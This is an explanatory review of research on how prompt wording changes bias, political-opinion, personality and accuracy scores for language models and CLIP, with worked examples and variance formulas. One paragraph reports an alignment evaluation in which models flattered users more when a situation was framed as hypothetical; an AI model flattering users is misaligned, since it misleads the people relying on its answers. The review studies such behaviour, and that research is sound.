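The two formats agreed better for demographic groups. When the twelve models identified gender in UTKFace, a set of face pictures, each model's accuracy gap between White people and others was below 3 points in both formats. But when Tan, Hu and Zhang asked Llama 3.2 90B to describe a person's ethnic background, it refused 95% of the time, which left too few answers to measure a gap.

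### No gender gap in a museum collection

Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026), in *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, tested whether CLIP rates art by women lower than art by men. They ran OpenAI's CLIP and a version of OpenCLIP on 534 works by men and 209 by women from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They used three pairs of prompts, each with a flattering description and a dismissive one, such as "a museum-quality masterwork" and "an amateur painting". A work's score was the probability the model assigned to the flattering description minus the probability it assigned to the dismissive one.

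| Prompt pair | OpenAI CLIP: men | OpenAI CLIP: women | OpenCLIP: men | OpenCLIP: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masterpiece or minor work | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Museum quality or amateur | 0.028 | 0.022 | −0.051 | −0.058 |
| Influential work or craft object | −0.034 | −0.038 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

None of the six differences between men's and women's works was statistically significant. The choice of prompt pair affected the scores much more than the artist's gender did. OpenCLIP's average score for men's works differed by 0.17 between the first two pairs, while the largest gender difference was about 0.01. The three pairs describe different qualities, so comparing them tests more than a change of wording.

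Singh and colleagues also ran equivalence tests on the average of the three pairs. For both models, the tests ruled out a gender difference larger than 0.25 standard deviations, but not one of 0.2, so a small bias remains possible.

The stronger objection is that the score may not measure artistic value at all. The artist's gender and the work's medium, century and shape together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. Singh and colleagues therefore call the measure coarse and insensitive, and warn that their result doesn't prove the models are fair. A score that hardly reflects how CLIP judges art could show no gender gap under any of the three prompt pairs even if CLIP undervalued women's work.

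## Do bias and opinion scores for language models survive rewording?

Many bias tests for language models also use templates. The evaluator writes a sentence with a gap, fills the gap with words for different groups and compares the model's outputs. The template usually forms the text to be classified, whereas in the FairFace test of CLIP, the prompts named the classes and the pictures showed the groups.

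One template for testing sentiment classifiers is "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]." The evaluator writes one sentence with "my son" and another with "my daughter", using the same emotion in both. An unbiased classifier should give both sentences the same probability of being positive, and should still do so if the evaluator rewords the template as "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation."

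Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, manually reworded templates from earlier bias tests and measured how much the results changed on four tasks. They used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. For three of the tasks, they first trained it on labelled examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about zero-shot classifiers.

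For each of seven sentiment templates, researchers tested whether the average probability of "positive" differed significantly between sentences about men and sentences about women. Of the 40 rewordings, 27 led to the same conclusion as the original template and 13 did not. Only one of the 13 reversed the direction of the bias. In the other 12, a significant difference disappeared or a new one appeared, which can happen when a small change moves a result across the significance threshold. All six rewordings of the template about "the situation" led to the same conclusion as the original.

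A clearer reversal came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "A doctor bought a coat" doesn't state the doctor's gender, so the right label for "A woman bought a coat" is "neutral". With the original template, RoBERTa predicted "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male words. When Seshadri and colleagues put both sentences into the passive, it predicted "neutral" 17.5 points more often for female words. The passive doesn't change the meaning, so this is good evidence that wording alone can reverse a bias score. But Seshadri and colleagues tried only three rewordings of this template, too few to tell how often such reversals occur.

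In toxicity detection, they measured how unevenly the classifier's errors fall on different groups. For false alarms, the measure is

$$\sum_{i} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_i\right|$$

where FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags overall and $\text{FPR}_i$ is that share for group $i$. Rewording lowered the measure from 7.69 to 5.78, but the same measure for missed toxic sentences rose from 1.22 to 2.77. A developer who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the reworded test shows less bias, and one who looked only at misses would conclude the opposite.

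The fourth task used RoBERTa as a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word in a sentence. The evaluator hides the gender word and measures how much a trait changes its probability:

$$\text{association} = \log \frac{p(\text{gender word} \mid \text{trait visible})}{p(\text{gender word} \mid \text{trait hidden})}$$

Suppose that making "brave" visible raises the probability of "he" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers that of "she" from 0.25 to 0.20. The associations are 0.18 for "he" and −0.22 for "she", so the model links "brave" more closely with men. The table shows the share of traits that RoBERTa linked more closely with men under three templates.

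| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]." | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE]." | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE]." | 6.1% | 2.7% |

The shares vary greatly across templates, but those for positive and negative traits always rise and fall together. The difference between the two columns shows whether the model associates one gender more with positive traits than with negative ones, and it never exceeds 4.5 points. The template mostly changes which gender the model associates with traits of any kind.

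The past tense also changes the meaning a little, since "he was brave" may describe someone who has died. Seshadri and colleagues say that their edits preserve meaning, but also that the edits "need not be semantically equivalent". The largest changes they report therefore reflect both the wording and some change in meaning.

### Tests that should agree with each other

Some evaluators try to avoid this problem with templates that add no meaning, such as "This is the [word]", so the choice among them shouldn't matter. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested this by drawing 20 random sets of ten professions and measuring how strongly the embeddings in each set were associated with gender. They then checked whether different templates ranked the sets in a similar order.

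The correlations between templates were often weak and sometimes negative. "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" contain the same words, yet their scores were slightly negatively correlated. However, the sets all came from one list of professions, so their levels of bias may have been similar, and random error would then determine much of the ranking. The templates agreed better when Delobelle and colleagues used the embedding of the inserted word instead of the whole sentence's embedding, which suggests that the template's supposedly neutral words had affected the sentence embedding.

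They also compared several bias measures with a practical test of whether a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies equally well for men and women. Some measures correlated strongly with the test results and others much less. Each correlation was calculated from only five models, so the differences between measures are uncertain.

Other tests have the model continue a prompt that mentions a group and measure how toxic the continuations are. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) applied three such tests (BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST) to ten language models. The correlation between tests was only 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias.

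They give six reasons for the low agreement. Three concern how the prompts are written: sentence structure, word choice, and similarity to the model's training data. The other three are differences in what the tests measure. HONEST counts hurtful words, while BOLD can measure toxicity or sentiment. Some prompts are more likely to provoke a hurtful reply. The tests also cover different groups. BOLD compares American actors with actresses, whereas HolisticBias includes transgender and non-binary people. Two tests of different groups can disagree even if both are accurate, so the low correlations can't all be due to wording.

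Zayed and colleagues then had three language models paraphrase the prompts, and searched for the combinations of paraphrases that made the tests agree best. This raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.98. But there are 6,435 ways to choose seven of 15 paraphrases, so there are about 41 million ways to pair a choice for one test with a choice for another. With only ten models, some of those pairs will agree closely by chance. Averaging over all the combinations, which avoids this selection, didn't bring a similar improvement. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the selected prompts measure bias more accurately.

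### Changing only the format of the question

*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) changed only the instructions and the case of the option letters in 2,016 items about gender from BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test. In one item, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model must say who the secretary was. The options are the man, the woman and "Not enough information".

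When the text doesn't answer the question, the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. When the text does answer it, the score is the accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus the accuracy when it doesn't. Both scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means no bias.

Hida and colleagues tested 12 open models from four families, including Llama 2, with nine prompt formats and no solved examples. A model's highest and lowest bias scores differed by 5 to 12 points on the unsettled questions and by 13 to 34 points on the settled ones. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the bias score on settled questions varied by 34 points, while accuracy varied by only 11.

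The format also affected comparisons between models. On the unsettled questions, the correlation between the 12 models' bias scores under two formats ranged from −0.18 to 0.77, depending on the pair of formats. With four solved examples in the prompt, the lowest correlation rose to 0.33. An evaluator looking for the least biased model could therefore have chosen a different one depending on the format.

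The construct (the quality that the test is meant to measure) stayed the same here, because changing "A" to "a" doesn't change the question. But most of these models could barely do the task. Even with solved examples, seven of the 12 answered fewer than 36% of the settled questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. If a model makes little use of the text, its answers may depend on things unrelated to gender, so these results may not hold for models that can answer the questions.

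### "She is cautious" or "her cautious personality"

Some rewordings are less clearly equivalent. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) tested whether masked language models link traits such as empathy more closely with men or with women. They call a template direct if it contains the word "personality", as in "she is known for her cautious personality", and indirect if it doesn't, as in "my mother is cautious".

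The table shows results for BERT-large, a model Google released in 2018. The score is the association with men minus the association with women, after adjusting for differences between templates and trait words.

| Trait | Indirect templates | Direct templates | All templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Serenity | 1.95 | −0.32 | 0.47 |
| Agreeableness | 1.74 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
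| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 | 1.01 |

The study found a bias in favour of men on all nine traits with the indirect templates, but none with the direct ones. Even with the indirect templates, gender explained only about 2% to 10% of the variation in scores.

The word "personality" may obscure a bias that the model has, or the two kinds of template may measure different things. Shrestha and colleagues added the word because a trait such as "clean" could otherwise refer to washing. If BERT associates the physical sense of a word with men, only the indirect templates would pick that up. The direct templates also differ in that one adds that people admire the person, and three contain a pronoun such as "her", which the evaluator has to hide as well. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and a score averaged over all six templates describes neither result well.

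Bias scores also depend on which traits are tested. For RoBERTa-large, four templates showed a bias in favour of women on most positive traits. When Shrestha and colleagues added negative traits and reversed their sign, the score for serenity went from −1.00 to −0.08, and the bias nearly disappeared for every trait except resourcefulness. The scores cancelled out, so the model must link many of the negative traits with women as well. As in the test by Seshadri and colleagues, using only positive traits would give a misleading answer about whether the model favours one gender.

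### Political opinions

A test of opinions has no right answers, so the evaluator can't use accuracy to check whether a new wording still works. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree for each, with no neutral option. Their answers give a position on two scales from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian.

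Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave this test to ten models. When the prompt didn't require one of the four options, most models rarely chose one. Even the model that chose most often did so for only 76% of the statements, and in most of the other replies that the researchers examined, the models wrote that they couldn't express an opinion. Evaluators usually add an instruction to choose, and one version in this study warned "or I will lose my job". The option a model picks when forced to choose may differ from the view it would express to an ordinary user.

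They then tested ten paraphrases of the opening question on two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, keeping the statements and answer options the same. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14.

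Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten paraphrases. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier work by David Rozado that found models leaned in the same political direction across different questionnaires. The evidence supports using such tests to find the general direction of a model's forced answers, but not the model's exact position or its view on a particular issue.

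Different questionnaires may also give similar results because they share a format that affects the models' answers. When Röttger and colleagues replaced the four options with writing tasks, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance, GPT-3.5's usual answer switched from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements and Mistral's on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction. The models may tend to agree with whatever statement appears in a multiple-choice question. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues review, GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the statements were negated, which supports this explanation.

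This difference reflects more than prompt sensitivity, because writing a blog post is a different task from answering a questionnaire. Someone worried about slanted essays should test essays rather than rely on questionnaire answers. But the models' positions also changed between versions of the writing task. Across ten versions, Mistral took both sides on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13.

### Are beliefs less stable than facts?

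Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three sets about beliefs and values, including the Political Compass. They used models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question and kind of prompt change, they measured consistency as the share of prompt variants that received the most common answer. If seven of ten variants receive the answer "agree", consistency is 0.7.

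| Kind of change | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Paraphrasing the instruction reduced consistency slightly more for beliefs than for facts, and substituting synonyms reduced it about equally for both. Changes to the layout and the options account for most of the difference in average consistency. The belief questionnaires use different answer scales from the factual tests, which may explain part of the gap.

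The figures for option order look doubtful. A model's consistency on a question is at least the share of variants it answers correctly, so an average of 0.485 implies that the models got at most 48.5% of the factual answers right. That is low for such questions. Gemma-2 answered about 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly when Hua and colleagues used an LLM judge. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer when they moved the options. But if their program mistakenly compared the options' letters instead of their content, a model that always chose the same content would look inconsistent. The figures for paraphrases and synonyms don't have this problem, since those changes leave the options in place.

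### Personas and prompts in personality tests

Researchers also have language models answer personality questionnaires in the role of an assigned persona. The answers should depend on the persona, not on incidental features of the prompt. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both in one experiment with 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols, for 3,125 prompts per item.

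For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They measured the difference between two prompts as how far probability must move along this scale to turn one prompt's distribution of answers into the other's. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, equivalent prompts for the same persona differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 scale points, depending on the model.

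Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each component explains. Their main measure is the artifact share,

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\sum_k R_k^2}{\sum_k R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

where $R_k^2$ is the share of the total variation explained by one of the four prompt components and $R_{\text{persona}}^2$ is the share explained by the choice of persona. If the persona explains 20% of the variation and the four components together explain 30%, the artifact share is 60%. The remaining 50% of the variation comes from combinations of components and doesn't enter the formula.

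The artifact share was above 50% for many items. The persona mattered more in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the prompt explained more than the persona on some items. In most models, the task instruction and option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or item did. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters A to E adds no information about personality, so a change in the construct being measured can't easily explain these effects.

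The 50% mark is somewhat arbitrary, because the share depends on how much the five personas differ. A very shy persona and a very outgoing one would produce larger differences on questions about sociability and so lower the artifact share. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas, drawn from a general collection, may contain too little information about the traits. They also read the answers from token probabilities, which can exaggerate sensitivity, as the work on rigid scoring showed. Their results are a strong reason for caution about small models scored this way, but they don't provide a general estimate of how much of a personality score comes from the prompt.

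There is less evidence on alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery. A five-day project in 2026 tried 26 kinds of rewording on 14 models and found noisy effects that differed between models and tests. It used only seven original prompts, so it was unlikely to detect a modest general effect. The most consistent result was that models flattered users more when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical, but this rewording also changes the situation itself.

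### When refusals change a bias score

Newer models may refuse to answer offensive questions, which creates a different problem for bias scores. In November 2026, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested geographic bias in models that return a probability for each possible answer. Among other things, the models rated the average intelligence of the residents of places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9, given the coordinates or the name of each place. Wongso and colleagues compared the ratings with infant mortality, which they used as a measure of poverty. Their bias score is

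$$B = \rho \times \text{MAD} \times \alpha^2$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant mortality, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and $\alpha$ is the share of questions that the model answers. A negative score means that the model gives poorer places lower ratings.

They then reworded the test for two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev, using 500 places. The table shows the results for intelligence when the models saw only the coordinates. The bias scores come from applying the formula to the rounded values in the other columns.

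| Prompt | Jev: correlation | Luna: correlation | Luna: MAD | Luna: answered | Luna: bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.75 | −0.48 | 0.10 | 90% | −0.039 |
| Reworded introduction | −0.75 | −0.41 | 0.07 | 96% | −0.026 |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.73 | −0.58 | 0.12 | 100% | −0.070 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.72 | −0.21 | 0.27 | 83% | −0.039 |
| Reversed scale | −0.76 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 39% | −0.010 |

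Jev answered every question, and its correlation with infant mortality barely changed. GPT-6 Luna's correlation was also negative under every wording, but its bias score was always close to zero because it rated nearly every place at about 5.0. The small score is reassuring for someone reading a single rating, but anyone ranking places by these ratings would still tend to put the poorer ones lower.

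Refusals also distort the score. Under the reversed scale, where 0.0 stands for the highest intelligence, GPT-6 Luna's refusals rose from 10% to 61%, and its bias score moved toward zero, from −0.039 to −0.010. But the ratings it did give were slightly more biased than before, and without the factor for refusals, the score would have gone from −0.048 to −0.069. Paraphrasing the topic as "How smart the people who live here are" stopped the refusals, and the score moved away from zero, to −0.070.

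Declining to rate people's intelligence by where they live may well be the best response, so a score can reasonably reward it. But the score then combines how often a model answers with how biased its answers are, and rewording the prompt can change one without improving the other.

Refusals can also distort the correlation, which uses only the answered questions. Suppose a model would rate residents of poor places 4 and residents of rich places 6, but a new wording makes it refuse to rate residents of poor places. The remaining ratings are all 6, so the gap disappears from the data even though the model's ratings of residents of poor places haven't improved.

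The reversed scale is also a harder task, which makes it a poor paraphrase. When Jev rated infant mortality itself on a reversed scale, a question with known answers, it spread its probability almost evenly over the options, and its ratings no longer matched the true rates. Reversing the scale can therefore make the test invalid, so GPT-6 Luna's correlation of only −0.01 under this scale, with place names instead of coordinates, doesn't show that the bias had gone.

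## When does prompt variation make a score invalid and not merely noisy?

Reversing a rating scale can make a test invalid, but many rewordings only make a score less certain. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator first has to decide what the score should estimate.

### What an accuracy figure can refer to

Suppose a classifier scores 74%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 86% with five prompts. At least three estimands could be called its accuracy.

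| Estimand | In the example | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under one fixed prompt | 79%, if a company uses the second prompt | The company's classifier is right 79% of the time | The model would do as well with someone else's prompt |
| Average accuracy over a stated population of prompts | 80% | A prompt drawn from this population will give about 80% on average | Any particular prompt will give 80% |
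| Accuracy under the best prompt found | 86% | The model can reach about 86% with the right prompt | People who write their own prompts will get 86% |

The average score means little until the evaluator states which population of prompts it represents. Five paraphrases by a language model and five messages from real customers may give different averages without either being wrong. Recent statistical work has begun to treat prompts as a sample. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), for example, estimates from a few trials how much performance varies among prompt templates.

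The highest score among several prompts also includes some luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tests each on a different set of 1,000 questions. The highest of the ten scores will be about 82% on average. Retesting the top-scoring prompt on new questions removes this inflation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a similar distinction for test questions in its report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. The two estimates may be almost the same, but the one for generalized accuracy is less certain because it depends on which questions happened to enter the benchmark.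 Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy (NIST's summary, *New Report*).

Both definitions concern questions, not prompts. The summary describes a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, but mentions no component for prompt wording. An evaluator who uses a single prompt could therefore estimate generalized accuracy well and still not know how the classifier would do with another prompt. The same reasoning applies to prompts, but the evaluator has to add them as a second population.

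### Half of the variance or 2.7% of it

Two published estimates of how much prompts matter differ widely, but they can both be right because one describes single answers and the other describes an average over many answers. For single answers, Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to changes in the prompt in the Brittlebench study. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes only 2.7% of the variance of an average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to prompts.

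A small example shows the difference. A model answers 100 questions under two prompts.

| Questions | Prompt A | Prompt B | Share of prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | right | right | 1 |
| 61–80 | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 81–100 | wrong | right | 0.5 |

Both prompts score 80%, yet the answers to 40 questions flip between right and wrong. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Romanou and colleagues split its variance into two parts:

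$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\text{questions}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}[Y]\big)}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\big[\text{Var}_{\text{prompts}}(Y)\big]}_{\text{changes within a question}}$$

The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A question that flips has variance 0.25 across the two prompts, and one that doesn't flip has variance 0. Since 40% of the questions flip, the average within-question variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The other 0.06 comes from differences between questions. Prompts therefore account for 62.5% of the variance in correctness, even though changing the prompt doesn't change the score.

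In Brittlebench, changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between runs. They describe their figure as an upper bound. The changes also include heavy typos and rows of quotation marks, so the result is weak evidence about how much ordinary rewording matters.

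Messing calls his framework total evaluation error. It adds up the uncertainty that each part of an evaluation contributes to the final average. For one model with fixed settings, and leaving out the terms for judges and for the randomness setting, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{QP}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{NVR}$$

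for $N$ questions, $V$ prompts and $R$ repetitions. Here $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance among questions, $\sigma_P^2$ the variance of the shifts that prompts cause on all questions alike, $\sigma_{QP}^2$ the variance of effects specific to one question with one prompt, and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between repeated runs. The 40 flips in the example are effects of one question with one prompt. With 200 questions and four prompts, the formula divides that term by 800, so such flips almost disappear from the average.

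The MMLU test used 200 questions, four prompts, three models, three settings for randomness and eight repetitions. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and all terms involving prompts together accounted for 2.7%.

That share applies to this design rather than to MMLU in general, because averaging over four prompts divides the prompt terms by four. With one prompt, the same formula gives a share of about 10%. With one prompt and ten times as many questions, it could reach about 40%, because the choice of questions would add much less uncertainty.

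The choice of prompts matters even more. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, many replies ended before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompts from 2.7% to 70%. This percentage is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the prompts used.

### Why more questions don't solve the problem

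Some prompts raise or lower accuracy on all questions alike. Adding questions can't remove such a shift, because the new questions have it too. If a model's accuracy is $p$ and its accuracy varies across prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma_P$, the standard error of its average accuracy, ignoring interactions between questions and prompts, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{V}}$$

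The table uses an accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts. Many evaluators calculate the error from the questions alone, as in the third column. The last column shows how often a 95% interval based on that smaller error would contain the true average over prompts.

| Design | Standard error | Error from questions alone | Interval contains the average |
|---|---|---|---|
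| 1,000 questions, one prompt | 2.4 points | 1.3 points | 71% |
| 10,000 questions, one prompt | 2.0 points | 0.4 points | 30% |
| 1,000 questions, ten prompts | 1.4 points | 1.3 points | 92% |

The last two designs both need 10,000 answers from the model, but using ten prompts reduces the error far more than asking ten times as many questions with one prompt. With one prompt, extra questions make the interval more misleading about other prompts, because it narrows around that prompt's accuracy. The interval is still correct 95% of the time for a company that uses only that prompt, so it is invalid only as a claim about other prompts.

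Messing found this pattern in a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In the simulation, language models judged the answers instead of people. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time. Both the judge and the prompt varied, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

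A small pilot study can show where extra effort would help most. The evaluator estimates each variance from the pilot and uses the formula to project the error of other designs. On MMLU, the best plan according to these projections was to add questions until all 200 were in use, and then add prompts. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of a design with only one prompt.

On AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge other models' replies, the projections favoured using more judges. The judge prompt's wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but combinations of prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%, because rewording the prompt changed some judges' verdicts more than others'. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Using five prompts,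 three judges and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many calls as one prompt and one judge, and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

Comparisons between models have their own limit, because more questions can't remove a shift that helps some models and hurts others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show this for scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks. With $n$ scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can't exceed

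$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of lasting differences between models and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is the variance of effects specific to one model with one scaffold. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.75 with three.

In Hardy and colleagues' study of scaffolds, the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 on real benchmarks. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised that reliability by at most 0.097. Rankings of complete systems, each a model plus its scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994, because any effect specific to that pairing is part of the performance a buyer wants to know. These numbers don't carry over to prompts, but the same limit on the benefit of adding tasks applies to any test condition that affects models differently.

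### When a wider interval isn't enough

Prompt variation makes a score invalid when the wording changes what the test measures or affects groups or models differently, or when the evaluator can pick a prompt after seeing the results. A wider interval around the score can't correct these problems, though it can account for variation among prompts that are interchangeable versions of one task.

Prompt variation can make a score invalid when it changes the construct being measured. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, treats validity as an argument for a particular reading of a score, not a fixed property of a test. Agreement between prompts meant to be equivalent, known as parallel-forms reliability, supports that argument only if the prompts are equivalent. Messing requires equivalent prompts to have the same task, content, answer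 format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

Tang and Jacob's descriptions of posture don't meet this requirement, because "a person seated on a chair" covers fewer pictures than "a person sitting". Averaging the two accuracies would give a precise estimate of performance on a mixture of two tasks. Adding "child" to CLIP's label set also changed what the rate of crime-related labels measured.

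The construct can be in doubt even when the prompts ask the same thing. Lin describes research that reported human-like moral preferences in GPT models, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg later reversed many of these preferences by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Suppose a model picks one option 90% of the time with the first labels and 10% of the time with the second. Averaging the two results to 50% would make the model look indifferent, although it strongly favours one option under each prompt.

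Even if a model gave the same answers under every prompt wording, that wouldn't show that the test is valid. Lin discusses one account of validity in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause the scores to change. A model might report anxiety under every wording because sentences expressing anxiety are common in its training data. Claims about text classification need less support, since the evaluator can compare the labels with correct answers and check that they stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

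Prompt wording can make a score invalid when it affects groups or models differently. Suppose 20% of the speeches by each of two parties are hostile, but a prompt leads a classifier to mislabel another 5% of one party's speeches as hostile. With 1,000 speeches from each party, a standard test would find the false difference between 20% and 25% statistically significant ($p$ about 0.007). With 10,000 from each, the $p$-value would be even smaller.

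Choosing the best-scoring prompt after seeing the results inflates the reported score. If scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten prompts will score about 3 points above the average, and the best of 27 about 4 points. Evaluators can legitimately report the best score if they label it as the best, but they mislead readers if they present it as typical accuracy or compare it with a rival model's score from a single prompt.

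Messing applies this calculation to Chatbot Arena, where an earlier investigation documented 27 private variants of Llama 4 before its launch, with only the top scorer published. Chatbot Arena rates models on the Elo scale, where a higher number means more wins. The table shows how many points a developer could expect to gain by submitting 27 equally good variants and reporting the best.

| Who decides the matches | With the 4,676 matches in the study | Projected to 3,464 votes per model |
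|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One language model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three language models with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

More votes greatly reduce the possible gain when people judge the matches, but much less when one language model with one prompt judges them. The model's preferences stay the same however many matches it judges, so a developer can tailor a variant to them.

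### Wrong conclusions from machine-labelled text

Social scientists often use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses with the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, about 89% of them zero-shot. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

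For each hypothesis, the study compared the result from the model's labels with the result from human labels. The model's labels could show a significant difference that the human labels didn't, miss one that the human labels did show, or show one in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the average of the error rate when the human labels show no difference and the error rate when they show one.

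| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases by this measure. The smallest Llama model did barely better overall than random labels. Random labels seldom produce false differences between groups because their errors are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o produced false differences more than three times as often, which suggests that its errors differ between groups. On one task, labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (weighted F1) still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

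Some of these errors occur when small changes move a result across the usual significance threshold of $p = 0.05$. The error rate was close to 70% for results near that threshold. But most of the errors are more than borderline cases, because in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, the effect estimated from the model's labels also differed significantly from the one estimated from human labels. The human labels contain mistakes too, although Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed.

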